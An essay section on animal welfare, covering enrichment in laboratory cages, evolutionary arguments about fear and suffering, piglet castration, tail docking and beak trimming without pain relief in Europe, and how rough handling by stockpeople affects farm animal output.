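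Some improvements may even benefit whoever keeps the animals. Meagher, Ahloy Dallaire and colleagues (2014), in *Benefits of a Ball and Chain*, gave half of 2,032 farmed mink two balls and a hanging chain or piece of hose, and found several signs of better welfare or productivity, including better breeding. In laboratories, Cait and colleagues found that better housing did not make results more variable. They also cite cases in which it changed the result, such as some flu vaccines that work much better in well-housed mice. An experimenter who cared only about the science would therefore have some reason to improve the cages. Present-day laboratories are an imperfect guide to a competent indifferent optimizer, because it would notice and make the improvements that served its goals.

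### Why a fed and sheltered animal might still be distressed

An animal that looked for a burrow only after a hawk appeared would usually be too late, so natural selection favours animals that act before the need is urgent. Randolph Nesse gives examples in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*. A desert animal moves into the shade before it overheats, and a sweet taste makes the pancreas release insulin before blood sugar rises. An artificial sweetener triggers the same release even though no sugar follows, because the reflex responds to the taste.

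Exploring helped the ancestors of laboratory mice find food and escape routes. The urge to explore probably persists in a cage, even though a full food dispenser makes exploring pointless. Laboratory mice will cross an electrified grid to reach a running wheel. In another experiment that Cait and colleagues cite, mice pushed weights that may have been heavier than themselves to get into a better cage. Unsatisfied urges may feel bad, since that would have led the animals' ancestors to act on them. If so, an animal can have everything it needs to stay alive and still be frustrated for much of the day.

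Fear has a related explanation. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, compares the body's defences to smoke detectors, which people set to go off too easily because a false alarm is a nuisance and a missed fire is a disaster. Suppose that running from a noise costs an animal 100 calories, and that failing to run from a lion costs it 10,000. If running always works, it is worth doing whenever

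p > 100 / 10,000 = 1%

where p is the chance that a lion made the noise. If the animal runs from a hundred noises that each carry a 1% chance, it will on average have fled one lion and 99 harmless noises. Altogether the running costs 10,000 calories, exactly as much as the attack it prevents.

The 99% figure applies to noises at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to be lions, so the overall share of false alarms is lower. Nesse calculates this share for an animal that can partly distinguish dangerous cues from harmless ones. If both kinds are equally common and missing a danger is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, an animal using the best threshold detects 98.6% of dangers, and 37% of its alarms are false. If a miss is a thousand times as harmful, half of its alarms are false. If a miss is that harmful and only one cue in ten is dangerous, 89% of its alarms are false.

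How unpleasant a false alarm feels matters in natural selection only so far as the feeling affects survival, so there is little selection pressure against needless fear. A laboratory is full of cues that would have meant danger to a wild mouse, such as bright light and huge animals reaching in from above, and a bare cage has nowhere to hide.

Caged rodents are not necessarily afraid most of the time. Nesse observes that people are not constantly alarmed, and that animals respond less to a cue that repeatedly leads to no harm. But each attack or narrow escape makes alarm easier to trigger the next time. A mouse might therefore get used to the noise of the ventilation but become more afraid of the hand that comes before an injection.

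### Negativity bias and average mood

Negativity bias, the stronger reaction to bad events than to good ones, could make a dull cage worse than it looks. In a 2001 review, Baumeister and colleagues found this bias in everyday life, close relationships and learning. In another review that year, Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman added that when good and bad things combine, people usually judge the whole to be worse than the sum of its parts, as when one cockroach ruins a meal.

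Neither review shows that the average mood is bad, because mood also depends on how often good and bad events happen. Baumeister and colleagues point out that good events can outweigh bad ones if there are enough of them. Suppose a good event adds 1 to a rat's day and a bad one subtracts 2. A wild rat with five good events and two bad ones would total +1. A cage might remove one bad event by keeping out predators, but also remove four good ones, leaving the rat at −1. A better cage that removed only two good events would leave it at +1. Most of the evidence that bad events have a stronger effect comes from people, and nobody knows how large the difference is in mice.

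### Ng's argument that suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature

If animals in nature mostly suffer, a keeper who ignores their feelings might be expected to do no better. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1995), in *Towards Welfare Biology*, gave an evolutionary argument that they do. Suppose that for every animal that reproduces, n others fail. Success brings enjoyment E, and failure brings suffering S. Together these feelings motivate the animal, but its body needs resources to produce them, C_E for the enjoyment and C_S for the suffering. If evolution gets the strongest total incentive, E + S, out of a limited budget, C_E + nC_S, then

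nE′(C_E) = S′(C_S)

where E′ and S′ are the extra feeling that a little more spending would produce. When n is large, intense suffering is expensive because so many animals experience it. Each failure therefore hurts less than each success pleases. Ng thought that the sheer number of failures would more than make up for this, so that total suffering, nS, would exceed E. He assumed only that suffering and enjoyment are equally costly to produce and that spending on either has diminishing returns.

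Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found a mistake in the last step. If the strength of a feeling is the amount of resources it uses raised to the power ¾, which does have diminishing returns, the equation gives E = n³S, where n is the number of failures for each success, E is the successful animal's enjoyment and S is the suffering of each failure. With two failures for each success, enjoyment is 8S and total suffering is only 2S. If the power is ¼, enjoyment is about 1.26S, so suffering is greater. If the power is ½, they are equal.

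In the corrected result, suffering exceeds enjoyment if the square of the function also has diminishing returns. Rewriting the equation as n = S′/E′ shows that nS is greater than E exactly when SS′ is greater than EE′, and these products are proportional to the slopes of the squared functions. Nobody knows whether real nervous systems meet this condition. Groff and Ng also try a logarithmic function, which they find more plausible because perception often works that way. With this function, the answer depends on the size of the budget, and a larger budget, which might correspond to more intense experience, shifts the balance towards suffering. They conclude that the evolutionary argument gives no reason to expect either suffering or enjoyment to predominate.

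Even a sound version of Ng's argument might not apply to caged animals. In the model, common suffering is mild because evolution has had time to adjust its strength to its frequency. A keeper can change how often animals suffer far faster than evolution can change how strongly they suffer. In the balanced case, with a power of ½ and two failures for each success, a success brings twice as much enjoyment as a failure brings suffering (E = 2S). If nine captive animals out of ten have the experiences that once went with failure, they suffer 9S in total while the tenth enjoys 2S. If only one in ten has them, the other nine enjoy 18S in total while that one suffers S. Laboratory rodents have escaped hunger and predators but lost burrows, nests and space, and the model gives no way to tell which of these changes matters more to them.

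### Adaptation, apathy and play

The evidence suggests that animals don't fully adapt to bare cages, though they do get used to harmless noises. The mink had spent most of their lives in plain cages and were still eager for anything new. Some of the survival studies followed rodents until at least half had died, and those in standard cages still died sooner. Generations of laboratory breeding haven't removed the motives of their wild ancestors either, since mice build elaborate nests as soon as they have suitable material.

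A deprived animal might instead sink into apathy, which might be closer to neutral than distress is. The mink in plain cages were not apathetic, but Meagher and Mason note that studies of other species conflict and that long boredom may turn into apathy or depression. Rodents in standard cages do show signs of depression. In the experiments Cait and colleagues pooled, they gave up more readily in tests of helplessness and showed less interest in rewards. Losing the capacity for pleasure would by itself only bring a life down towards neutral. But the same kind of housing also increased signs of anxiety, and depression in people is usually very unpleasant, so apathy of this kind looks more like a result of distress than an alternative to it.

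A stronger objection is that caged rodents also feel pleasure. They eat, groom one another and sleep in a heap, and young rats wrestle in play. The studies of illness and pessimism compare one cage with another and don't add up these good experiences, so they can't rule out that a caged life is worse than it should be but still worth living. The amount of pleasure must vary a great deal, since nearly a third of the studies in Cait and colleagues' analysis kept their animals alone, unable to play or huddle together. A rat with companions and nesting material may well have more pleasure than suffering in its life, while a solitary mouse that is always slightly cold may well suffer much more than it enjoys.

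### Measurements that could separate neutral from bad

Most measures of animal welfare only rank conditions. If a mouse works to enter another cage, that cage is probably more pleasant, but the old one may have been tolerable. Judgement bias tests have the same limitation. *Happy hamsters?* cautions that there is no baseline for calling an animal optimistic or pessimistic in absolute terms, so the test can detect a change in mood but not whether the mood is good or bad. *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks*, a 2026 review, adds that the results can depend on how animals learn the task and how often they repeat it.

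A better measure would have a natural zero between unpleasant and pleasant. Meagher and Mason mention the startle reflex, which grows stronger around something unpleasant and weaker around something rewarding. Experimenters could teach an animal to associate a smell with its home cage, then startle it elsewhere, with and without that smell. A stronger startle with the smell would suggest that the animal finds its cage unpleasant, and a weaker one would suggest that it finds the cage pleasant. The test would have to take place somewhere the animal was at ease, because otherwise even a bad cage might seem pleasant by comparison.

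Experimenters could also test whether an animal prefers being awake in its cage to having no experience at all, by letting it work for a drug that makes it sleep. If animals in bare cages worked for the drug and animals in good cages ignored it, that would be evidence that being awake in a bare cage is worse than neutral. The drug would have to give no pleasure itself. Rats in impoverished housing work harder for amphetamine, for example, but this may only mean that they are bored and want stimulation.

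## Castration, beak trimming and tail docking without pain relief

Pain from surgery is much harder to overlook than the cold or boredom of a mouse in a bare laboratory cage, and drugs can relieve at least some of it. Yet workers on most European pig farms castrate male piglets and cut off part of their tails, and egg producers in many countries remove the tips of chicks' beaks, usually without anaesthesia, which blocks sensation during a procedure, and often without analgesia, which relieves pain, including afterwards. The drugs can be cheap, but producers earn nothing from using them.

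### What the operations involve and how much they hurt

Farmers castrate pigs mainly to prevent boar taint, a smell in the meat that people compare to urine, manure or sweat. It comes from two substances that build up in uncastrated males. According to *Comparison between Intramuscular and Intranasal Administration of Sedative Drugs*, boar taint affects between 10% and 75% of uncastrated males from about five months of age. Lin-Schilstra and Ingenbleek (2021), in *Examining Alternatives to Painful Piglet Castration Within the Contexts of Markets*, estimate that farmers in the European Union surgically castrate about 90 million piglets a year.

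Castrating a piglet takes less than a minute. *Optimal Methods of Documenting Analgesic Efficacy in Neonatal Piglets Undergoing Castration* (Sheil and Polkinghorne, 2020) describes the usual method. A worker holds down a piglet between two and seven days old, cuts open the scrotum, pulls out the testicles and severs the spermatic cords, which is probably the most painful step. The worker then sprays the wound with antiseptic, leaves it open to heal and returns the piglet to its mother.

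Piglets struggle and squeal when anyone restrains them, so squealing alone proves little about pain. Stress hormones are not much better evidence. They rise after castration, but Sheil and Polkinghorne cite experiments in which they rose about as much in anaesthetized piglets, because the body reacts to damaged tissue and lost blood even when the animal feels nothing. Comparing piglets castrated with and without a local anaesthetic is more informative. *Pig castration* (De Briyne, Berg and colleagues, 2016) cites a study in which piglets given lidocaine moved less and squealed less intensely during castration, and pain is the obvious explanation for the difference.

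The pain also continues after surgery. *Behavior of Piglets in an Observation Arena before and after Surgical Castration* compared 178 piglets. Those castrated without local anaesthesia showed signs of pain, such as changes in tail position, more often than those that received it, and uncastrated piglets showed the fewest signs. A day later, when the anaesthetic had worn off, some of the treated groups still hunched their backs or wagged their tails more than they had before surgery. Other studies report signs of pain for up to four days. Four days is a small part of the roughly six months a pig lives before slaughter, so castration alone is unlikely to make its whole life bad, but it is better evidence of how farms treat pain they know about and could reduce.

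Workers also dock tails in the first week of life, by cutting, clipping or burning through part of the tail. They do it to stop pigs from biting one another's tails, which causes wounds and infections. *Impact of Routine Management Procedures on the Welfare of Suckling Piglets* (Schmid and Steinhoff-Wagner, 2022) describes an experiment in which piglets with docked tails and notched ears made more high-pitched calls than piglets that were only handled. Because the piglets underwent both procedures, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from docking. Researchers disagree about the least painful method. Schmid and Steinhoff-Wagner list docking with a hot iron among the techniques that increase pain, whereas the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU, recommends heat over a cold blade.

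Beak trimming reduces the damage hens do by pecking one another. Workers usually trim chicks within ten days of hatching, using a hot blade or an infrared beam. The beam kills the tip of the beak, which then wears away or drops off. The tip contains many nerve endings. Hens that lose it to a hot blade later in life can develop neuromas, tangles of regrowing nerve that may cause lasting pain. They also use their beaks less for weeks. Chicks trimmed in their first days seem to recover much better.

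### What pain relief costs

*Comparison of the competitiveness for Danish, Dutch, and German piglet producers* calculated the cost of castrating with anaesthesia on typical farms. In Denmark, an injection of the local anaesthetic procaine adds about EUR 0.30 per male piglet and raises the cost of producing a piglet by less than 1%. In Germany, the anaesthetic gas isoflurane adds EUR 1.93 to 3.81 per male piglet and raises the production cost by about 5%. Anaesthesia for all 90 million piglets would cost EUR 27 million a year at the Danish price and EUR 174 million to 343 million at the German price. These totals are rough because wages and farm sizes vary between countries.

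An indifferent keeper would refuse even the Danish injection. Most farmers care at least a little about their pigs, so their refusal to spend 30 cents on pain relief is harder to explain.

One reason farmers don't use pain relief is that a small increase in costs can take away a large share of profit. Suppose a farmer spends EUR 50 on raising a male piglet and sells it for EUR 53. The injection adds only 0.6% to the cost but reduces the profit by 10%. The farmer can rarely recover the money by charging more, since shoppers can't tell from the meat whether the pig had an anaesthetic. When De Briyne and colleagues asked veterinarians across Europe what hindered reform, the most common answer was that consumers would not cover the extra cost.

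Competition across borders makes this worse. In the three-country comparison, the new costs made Danish and German producers less competitive than Dutch ones, and German producers also lost profit relative to Danish ones. A government that requires a more expensive method puts its farmers at a disadvantage unless other countries do the same. Dutch farms that castrate for export use carbon dioxide to make piglets unconscious. Pigs find the gas strongly unpleasant because it irritates and suffocates them before they pass out.

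Anaesthesia also takes time. De Briyne and colleagues cite an estimate that a local anaesthetic increases the labour of castration by 39% to 52%. The drug needs several minutes to work, so someone has to pick up each piglet twice. In two-thirds of the countries surveyed, only a veterinarian could give anaesthetics or painkillers. In four countries, more than a fifth of castrated piglets received both kinds of drug. Three of these countries allowed farmers to give the drugs themselves. In the fourth, Norway, veterinarians did the work, and 99% of castrated piglets received both.

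Some of the reluctance comes from the drugs' limitations. Anti-inflammatory painkillers, the most common kind of analgesia, do little to relieve the pain of the cut. In one large study, isoflurane adequately anaesthetized only 77% of piglets, and a piglet still drowsy from the anaesthetic may be crushed by its mother. Respondents in half of the countries told De Briyne and colleagues that the available methods were not practical and effective. But in all four countries with wide experience of combining anaesthesia and analgesia, respondents said their method was both. This suggests that farmers elsewhere could solve many of the practical problems, though the four countries may have had better drugs or veterinary services to begin with.

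Respondents often listed azaperone among the drugs in use. It is a sedative that does not relieve pain, although veterinarians sometimes give it before an anaesthetic. It makes piglets easier to handle, so a farmer who cared only about labour might still buy it.

### The promise of 2010

In 2010 the European Commission and the Belgian presidency of the EU brought together farmers, meat companies, retailers, scientists, veterinarians and animal welfare groups. Thirty-three of these organizations signed a voluntary agreement, the European Declaration on alternatives to surgical castration of pigs. Under it, farmers were to castrate pigs only with prolonged analgesia, anaesthesia or both from January 2012, and to stop surgical castration altogether by 2018.

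*Practice on castration of piglets in Europe*, a 2009 survey that predates the Declaration, found that of the roughly 125 million male pigs slaughtered each year, farmers left about 20% uncastrated, castrated less than 3% with anaesthesia and castrated the rest without it. They used analgesia even more rarely.

De Briyne and colleagues repeated the survey in 24 countries in late 2015. By then farmers surgically castrated 61% of male pigs. Of these, 54% received no pain relief, 41% received analgesia alone and 5% received both analgesia and anaesthesia. Farmers therefore castrated about a third of all male pigs (54% of 61%) surgically without any drug, down from more than three-quarters in the earlier survey. Very little of this improvement came from anaesthesia, because the pigs that received both drugs made up only about 3% of all male pigs, almost the same share as farmers had castrated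 with anaesthesia in 2009. Most of the piglets that benefited got a painkiller that could help them afterwards but did little during the operation.

Between one and five respondents per country estimated these figures, because most governments don't collect reliable statistics. De Briyne and colleagues nevertheless had no doubt that both deadlines were far out of reach. They thought pig producers were unlikely to follow the Declaration unless it became mandatory.

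Later developments have mostly confirmed their view. Lin-Schilstra and Ingenbleek reported in 2021 that neither goal had been met and that only six countries had legislated. Legislation doesn't always require anaesthesia. Austria lets farmers castrate piglets under seven days old without it if they give analgesia afterwards. Zalewska, Batorska and colleagues (2026) note in *Surgical Castration of Piglets* that EU law still permits castration without anaesthesia up to the seventh day of life, and that many member states disagreed with the Declaration's terms. The Commission had promised to propose new animal welfare laws by the end of 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU’s new Livestock Strategy prioritizes competitiveness amid animal welfare concerns*. The proposal on pigs is now due in 2027, according to Food Ingredients First's *EU Livestock Strategy revives cage-free farming push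 as Brussels targets protein security*.

The United States has no law that requires pain relief for castration, as *Impact of observation duration on behavioural pain assessment and intra-observer reliability* noted in 2025. In 2023, *Validation of the Unesp-Botucatu pig composite acute pain scale (UPAPS) in piglets* reported that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any drug specifically for pain in pigs, so farmers needed a veterinarian's supervision to use a drug for that purpose. Sigle, in *Piglet Castration and Pain Relief Drugs*, links the lack of an approved drug to the difficulty of proving that one works. The FDA wants such proof, and the American veterinary drug industry claims that it has no validated way to measure pain in piglets. Pain in piglets is hard to measure, as the results on stress hormones show. But other countries have approved such drugs, and a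 company has little reason to pay for better trials if few farmers would buy the product.

For *Animal welfare and sustainability in pork production*, Lagoda, Moak and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten pig producers and veterinarians, seven in Canada and three in the United States. Eight used pain relief when they processed piglets. Those who used none were American, and Canada's code of practice requires pain relief. Six respondents said they provided it because industry guidelines or a slaughterhouse contract called for it, while one who provided none said that nobody had given any direction. Ten people recruited mostly through professional contacts can't represent an industry, but their answers are consistent with the European surveys.

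### Injuries that the housing helps to cause

Farmers castrate animals to improve the quality of the meat, so they would have a reason to do it in any kind of barn. Tail docking and beak trimming, however, prevent injuries that the animals' housing helps to cause.

Pigs have a strong urge to root and chew, and in a bare pen, another pig's tail may be the most interesting thing within reach. EFSA's review, *Welfare of pigs on farm* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022), lists lack of space, unsuitable floors, poor air, illness and badly formulated feed among the main risk factors for tail biting. Loose materials such as straw and hay usually reduce biting more than single objects. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that docking can reduce injuries from biting, but that farmers don't need it if housing and management are good, and should not do it routinely. They advise farmers who still dock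 to do it when piglets are young and to avoid cutting close to the base of the tail, where it does more damage to bone and nerves.

Similarly, a hen without litter to scratch and peck in may peck at other hens' feathers instead. The link with confinement is less simple than in pigs, because pecking can spread more easily through a large flock in a barn than among the few birds in a cage. Norway, Sweden and Finland forbid beak trimming and still produce eggs, but farmers there have to manage light, litter and feed carefully.

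Even an indifferent farmer has a reason to prevent tail biting, because bitten pigs get infections and some die. If docking were impossible, these losses might make straw and extra space worth paying for, and the pigs would be better off. But docking is cheaper, and it removes much of the financial loss that boredom and crowding would otherwise cause, so the farmer has much less reason to change the pen. The pig loses part of its tail and still has nothing to chew. The argument that productive animals have to be kept well depends on poor welfare reducing profits, so it is weaker wherever a keeper can cheaply prevent the loss without improving the animal's conditions.

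Some farmers and veterinarians defend tail docking as a way to prevent worse injuries. One interviewed by Lagoda and colleagues called it "the lesser of two evils", and several said that an undocked pig would probably have its tail chewed off later. In Vet Times' *Vets accused of putting commercial considerations before welfare priorities* (2026), Britain's Pig Veterinary Society argues that outbreaks of biting can kill many pigs and that vets should use every available tool to prevent biting. If the pen can't be changed, docking may well prevent more pain than it causes. The Animal Law Foundation, the campaign group the society was answering, objects that the law already requires a suitable environment and that providing one would stop much of the biting.

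EU law has forbidden routine tail docking since 1994. It allows docking only where pigs have been injured and the farmer has first tried other measures, including changes to the housing. The Pig Site's *Majority of pigs are still tail docked in Europe, despite legislation* (2018) reports a survey of 24 countries in which farmers still routinely docked 77% of pigs. In Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, the figure was below 5%. Compassion in World Farming's *EU legislation on the tail docking of pigs* (2025), a letter from campaign groups, quotes a 2021 statement by the European Commission that docking was routine in 26 of 28 countries. The European Parliament's *Illegal docking of piglet tails in the Netherlands*, a question to the Commission, puts the Dutch figure at 99% of piglets, all docked without anaesthetic.

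A minimum standard protects animals only if farmers expect someone to enforce it. In June 2026, the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) urged the EU to penalize governments that ignore the pig directive and to withdraw farm subsidies from their countries. At present, a farmer who obeys the law pays for straw and space that a competitor can usually skip at no cost.

### Alternatives to surgical castration

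Farmers can avoid boar taint without surgery by using immunocastration, a vaccine against the hormone that controls the testicles. A pig receives two doses at least four weeks apart, with the second ideally three to four weeks before slaughter. Until the second dose he behaves like any uncastrated male, so he may still fight with other pigs and mount them. The EU has permitted the vaccine since 2009, and Australian farmers use it widely.

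The other option is to leave males uncastrated. They need less feed to gain the same weight, but they fight and mount more, and some of their meat will smell. British and Irish farmers limit the smell by sending pigs to slaughter young and light, before they are sexually mature. Nielsen and colleagues judge immunocastration better for welfare than leaving males uncastrated, because vaccinated pigs mount less and have fewer skin wounds, penile injuries and leg problems.

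Countries have made very different choices, as the estimates that De Briyne and colleagues collected in 2015 show.

| Country | Entire males | Immunocastrated | Surgically castrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 98% | under 1% | 2% |
| Spain | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Netherlands | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Germany | 20% | under 1% | 80% |
| Belgium | 15% | 18% | 67% |
| Italy | 2% | 5% | 93% |

Much of the variation comes from what each country sells. Italian farmers raise many pigs to a heavy weight for traditional hams, and by that age uncastrated males are likely to have the smell known as boar taint. Exporters have to satisfy foreign buyers, who may reject meat from uncastrated or vaccinated pigs. Raising uncastrated males saves considerably on feed, but De Briyne and colleagues cite an estimate that this saving is lost if more than 2.5% of slaughtered pigs have boar taint. Slaughterhouses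 also lacked an accepted test that could detect tainted carcasses at production-line speed.

Lin-Schilstra and Ingenbleek interviewed 39 people in and around the pork industry, mostly from the Netherlands, France, Slovenia and Germany. The interviewees were generally willing to give up painful castration but disagreed on what should replace it. Their preferences depended on the size and structure of the industry and on whether it competed on price or quality. The European Commission at first favoured a single method for the whole EU, to avoid barriers to trade. Lin-Schilstra and Ingenbleek recommend allowing several.

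Immunocastration has spread slowly because most European retailers refused the meat, fearing that customers would dislike it. Yet in large surveys, over 60% of consumers who had been told about the issue preferred the vaccine to surgery with anaesthesia. Two of the people Lagoda and colleagues interviewed said that North American slaughterhouses can also be an obstacle. Breeders are also working on animals that don't need such procedures, including hens that peck less, cattle without horns and pigs gene-edited to need no castration.

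### Who changed the practice, and why

Where farmers began to use pain relief, someone who cared about the animals' pain had usually pushed for it. Norway banned castration without it in 2002, and Switzerland and Sweden followed in 2010 and 2016. Retailers have had a similar effect. Colruyt, a large Belgian supermarket chain, has accepted only pork from vaccinated pigs since the end of 2010, which is the main reason Belgium had the highest rate of immunocastration in the survey. Colruyt may have acted partly to improve its image, but that would have worked only because some of its customers cared about pigs.

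Some of the moves away from surgery need no such explanation, because an indifferent keeper would also make them wherever they were profitable. Uncastrated males need less feed, so a British farmer who slaughters pigs young may leave them intact without thinking about pain at all. Only two of the ten people whom Lagoda and colleagues interviewed mentioned welfare as even an indirect reason for adopting immunocastration, and one producer would have preferred it because it saves labour. Some of the researchers work for Zoetis, which makes the vaccine, so they had no obvious motive to play down its benefits for welfare.

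The people who do the cutting often mind it. Six of the ten respondents said their staff disliked castration and tail docking, and one said workers were "thrilled" to hear they would no longer have to castrate pigs by hand. Another said new workers could find the procedures traumatizing but got used to them. Unhappy workers may leave, which gives a farm some reason to stop, but their discomfort fades with practice and seldom changes a decision about costs.

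Farmers who care only a little about their animals' pain can act on that concern more easily when their competitors have to do the same. The Danish pig industry began requiring painkillers for castration in 2009, two years before the law did. Every Danish producer then had to buy them, so no farmer lost money to Danish competitors by using them.

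## Rough handling of farm animals that lowers their output

A worker who hits or shouts at a cow seldom saves the farm anything, unlike a farmer who saves the price of painkillers by castrating piglets without them. Fear may also make the cow give less milk. Better handling is therefore one of the welfare improvements that can raise output, and a competent keeper would want it even without caring about the cow.

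Rough handling is nevertheless common. A 2025 survey, *An Investigation of Dairy Cattle Welfare in Commercial Iranian Farms*, reports that workers on 37 of 60 farms both hit the cows and shouted or made other loud noises. Workers did one or the other on 15 farms and neither on 8. On three farms they were violent, for example hitting cows on the head.

Much of the research on this problem comes from Paul Hemsworth, Grahame Coleman and their colleagues in Australia. They study stockpeople, the workers who handle and look after farm animals, and argue that a stockperson's beliefs about cows or pigs eventually affect how much the animals produce.

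### From a worker's beliefs to an animal's output

*The Animal-Human Interface in Farm Animal Production* (Acharya, Hemsworth and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence for each step. Stockpeople who believe that cows move only when forced tend to slap them, shout and make sudden movements. Those who think it worthwhile to pat cows and talk to them do these things less. Roughly handled animals learn to fear people because they associate them with unpleasant events. *Review of human-animal interactions and their impact on animal productivity and welfare* (Zulkifli, 2013) cites evidence that pigs strongly avoid people after only 15 to 30 seconds of unpleasant handling a day.

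A frightened animal releases stress hormones, mainly cortisol in pigs and cattle and corticosterone in hens. A short burst is useful because it frees energy and sharpens attention. But if the fear returns every day, the hormones can stay high even when nobody is near. The animal then converts food into growth less efficiently, and the hormones suppress the brain signals that control the ovaries and testes. Fear can also reduce a cow's milk immediately by blocking the release of oxytocin, the hormone that makes the udder squeeze out its milk. Acharya and colleagues describe an experiment in which more milk stayed in the udder when a person who had treated the cows roughly stood nearby than when a gentle handler did.

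Experimenters have tested the effects of handling by treating similar animals differently. They typically slapped, hit or shocked some pigs that came near or failed to move away, and patted or stroked others that approached. Hemsworth, in *Impact of human-animal interactions on health & productivity of farm animals*, gives these results from a 1987 experiment:

| Handling | Seconds before the pig approached a person | Growth (grams a day) | Resting cortisol (ng/ml) |
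|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 10 | 455 | 1.6 |
| Control | 92 | 458 | 1.7 |
| Inconsistent | 175 | 420 | 2.6 |
| Rough | 160 | 404 | 2.5 |

The roughly handled pigs grew 12% more slowly than the control pigs. Inconsistent handling was nearly as harmful, which suggests that a few kind gestures don't make up for frequent slaps. Rough handling significantly reduced growth or pregnancy rates in five of the six pig experiments that Hemsworth lists. In an experiment on dairy cows, roughly handled cows gave 16.7 kg of milk a day and gently handled cows gave 18.0 kg. Lameness was also far more common among the roughly handled cows (48% against 6%).

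Zulkifli cites two experiments in which rough handling did not slow the growth of pigs living in groups, and suggests that companions may protect them psychologically. If so, the owner of such pigs would lose little by handling them roughly.

### Fear and output on commercial farms

On farms, researchers usually measure fear by how far an animal keeps from an unfamiliar person. An experimenter walks towards a cow and notes how close he gets before she moves away, which is her flight distance. Or he stands still and times how long an animal takes to approach, or counts the chickens within half a metre of him. In *The Human-Animal Relationship in Australian Caged Laying Hens* (Edwards, Coleman and colleagues, 2019), a researcher walked along the cages at one step per second with a video camera. She later measured the distance to the first hen that still had its head outside the cage. A greater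 distance meant the hens had withdrawn sooner.

These tests measure avoidance, which can have causes other than fear. Edwards and colleagues found that hens in taller cages withdrew sooner, perhaps because they had more room to back away or the researcher's face was closer.

Hemsworth compares farms by average fear score, average output and how roughly workers handle the animals. Each number in the table is the correlation from one study. A correlation of −1 means that one quantity falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

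| Animals | Fear and output | Rough handling and fear |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | −0.51, −0.55, −0.01 | 0.45, 0.01, 0.40 |
| Dairy cows | −0.46, −0.27 | 0.31, 0.32, 0.40 |
| Meat chickens | −0.57, −0.10, −0.39 | 0.43, 0.32 |
| Laying hens | −0.58 | none listed |

Output here means piglets per sow, milk, eggs, or how well meat chickens survive and convert feed into weight. Greater fear went with lower output in all nine correlations, but only five are statistically significant, and one of the three pig studies found almost no correlation. Even the stronger correlations leave most of the variation in output unexplained. *Behavioural response to humans and the productivity of commercial dairy cows* (2000), a study of 31 farms, found that fear accounted for 19% of the variation in milk yield.

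Correlations between farms can't show that fear lowers output. A badly run farm may have both rough workers and poor feed, and the feed could explain the lower milk yield. Causation can also run the other way, since workers are more likely to hit an animal slowed by lameness. In the 31-farm study, several kinds of handling were related to milk yield but only weakly related to how the cows behaved towards people, although fear is supposed to link handling to yield.

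The evidence from poultry is weaker. Cransberg, Hemsworth and Coleman (2000), in *Human factors affecting the behaviour and productivity of commercial broiler chickens*, found no relationship between workers' beliefs and their behaviour on meat chicken farms. They did find that workers' behaviour was linked to the birds' fear, and fear to output, but Zulkifli notes that these links were smaller than in pigs and cows. Workers on chicken farms look after very many birds and rarely touch them, so there is less of a relationship between worker and bird to study.

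Edwards and colleagues had more puzzling results from 19 houses of caged hens. The flocks that let the researcher come closest stayed near peak egg production about five weeks longer than those that withdrew soonest. However, the stockpeople's behaviour did not reliably predict which flocks withdrew. The flocks that withdrew soonest also had the lowest levels of stress hormone in their eggs, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Edwards and colleagues had no definite explanation for this. Flocks in quiet houses laid well for about five weeks longer than those in the noisiest houses, where much of the noise came from leaf blowers and air hoses workers used to remove dust.

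### Trials that trained the workers

If fear lowers output, training stockpeople to be gentler should raise output. Hemsworth, Coleman and Barnett (1994) tested this on commercial pig farms in *Improving the attitude and behaviour of stockpersons towards pigs*. Of the 35 farms they selected, 25 completed the two-year study, 13 with training and 12 without. *Evaluation of the effects of training methodologies* describes the programme, which included lessons on pig behaviour, videos, posters and regular newsletters. The training improved the workers' attitudes and reduced the share of their contacts with pigs that were rough. Acharya and colleagues count the trials in the pig industry as evidence that such training also reduces fear and improves output, though a trial with 25 farms can't measure the gain precisely.

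*The effects of cognitive behavioral intervention on the attitude and behavior* (2002) reports two randomized trials on dairy farms, one on 29 farms and one on 94. In the 29-farm trial, trained workers held more favourable beliefs about handling cows and hit or slapped them less. Their cows let people come closer on average, but on 36% of the trained farms they did not. Milk yield did not differ significantly between trained and untrained farms.

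The researchers then found that the trained farms where fear had declined produced more milk than all the other farms. This fits the theory but is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison, because the farms where training worked may have had better managers, who would have got more milk anyway.

The 94-farm trial found a significant rise in milk yield. Hemsworth reports 580 litres per cow a month on farms that received training and 551 on the others, a gain of about 5%. Milk protein and fat also rose.

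It is less certain that reduced fear produced the extra milk. In Hemsworth's figures for the dairy trials, average flight distance was 4.2 metres with training and 4.5 without, which seems a small change to account for a 5% gain. Cortisol in the milk was 32% lower with training, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Acharya and colleagues suggest that a better attitude to animals can also make workers more satisfied with their jobs and more willing to learn, so trained workers may have done other parts of their work better too. The explanation wouldn't matter to an owner who wanted only milk, but it matters for the cows, because a gain from cleaner milking, for example, would leave them just as frightened.

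*Training of transport drivers improves their handling of pigs during loading* (Wilhelmsson, Hemsworth and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that trained ten Swedish drivers who take pigs to slaughter. After training, the odds of a moderately or strongly rough action in any five seconds of loading were 55% lower, and the odds of a gentle one were 97% higher. The study was small and had no control group, and most drivers loaded pigs at different farms before and after training. Still, the results suggest that workers can change how they handle animals even in a stressful job.

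### Why owners leave the gain uncollected

If rough handling in the milking parlour lowers a herd's milk yield by 5%, the loss is hard to notice and harder to trace to its cause, because feed, weather and the age of the herd also affect yield and the farmer has no identical herd of calmer cows for comparison. Grandin (2018), in *Welfare Problems in Cattle, Pigs, and Sheep that Persist*, describes how managers overlook even visible damage if it develops slowly, which she calls "bad becoming normal". Lame cows give less milk, yet dairy managers greatly underestimate how many of their own cows are lame. In one North American study, a quarter of dairy cows were classified as lame. Farms in Wisconsin reduced lameness after they began to measure it regularly, with help from university advisers.

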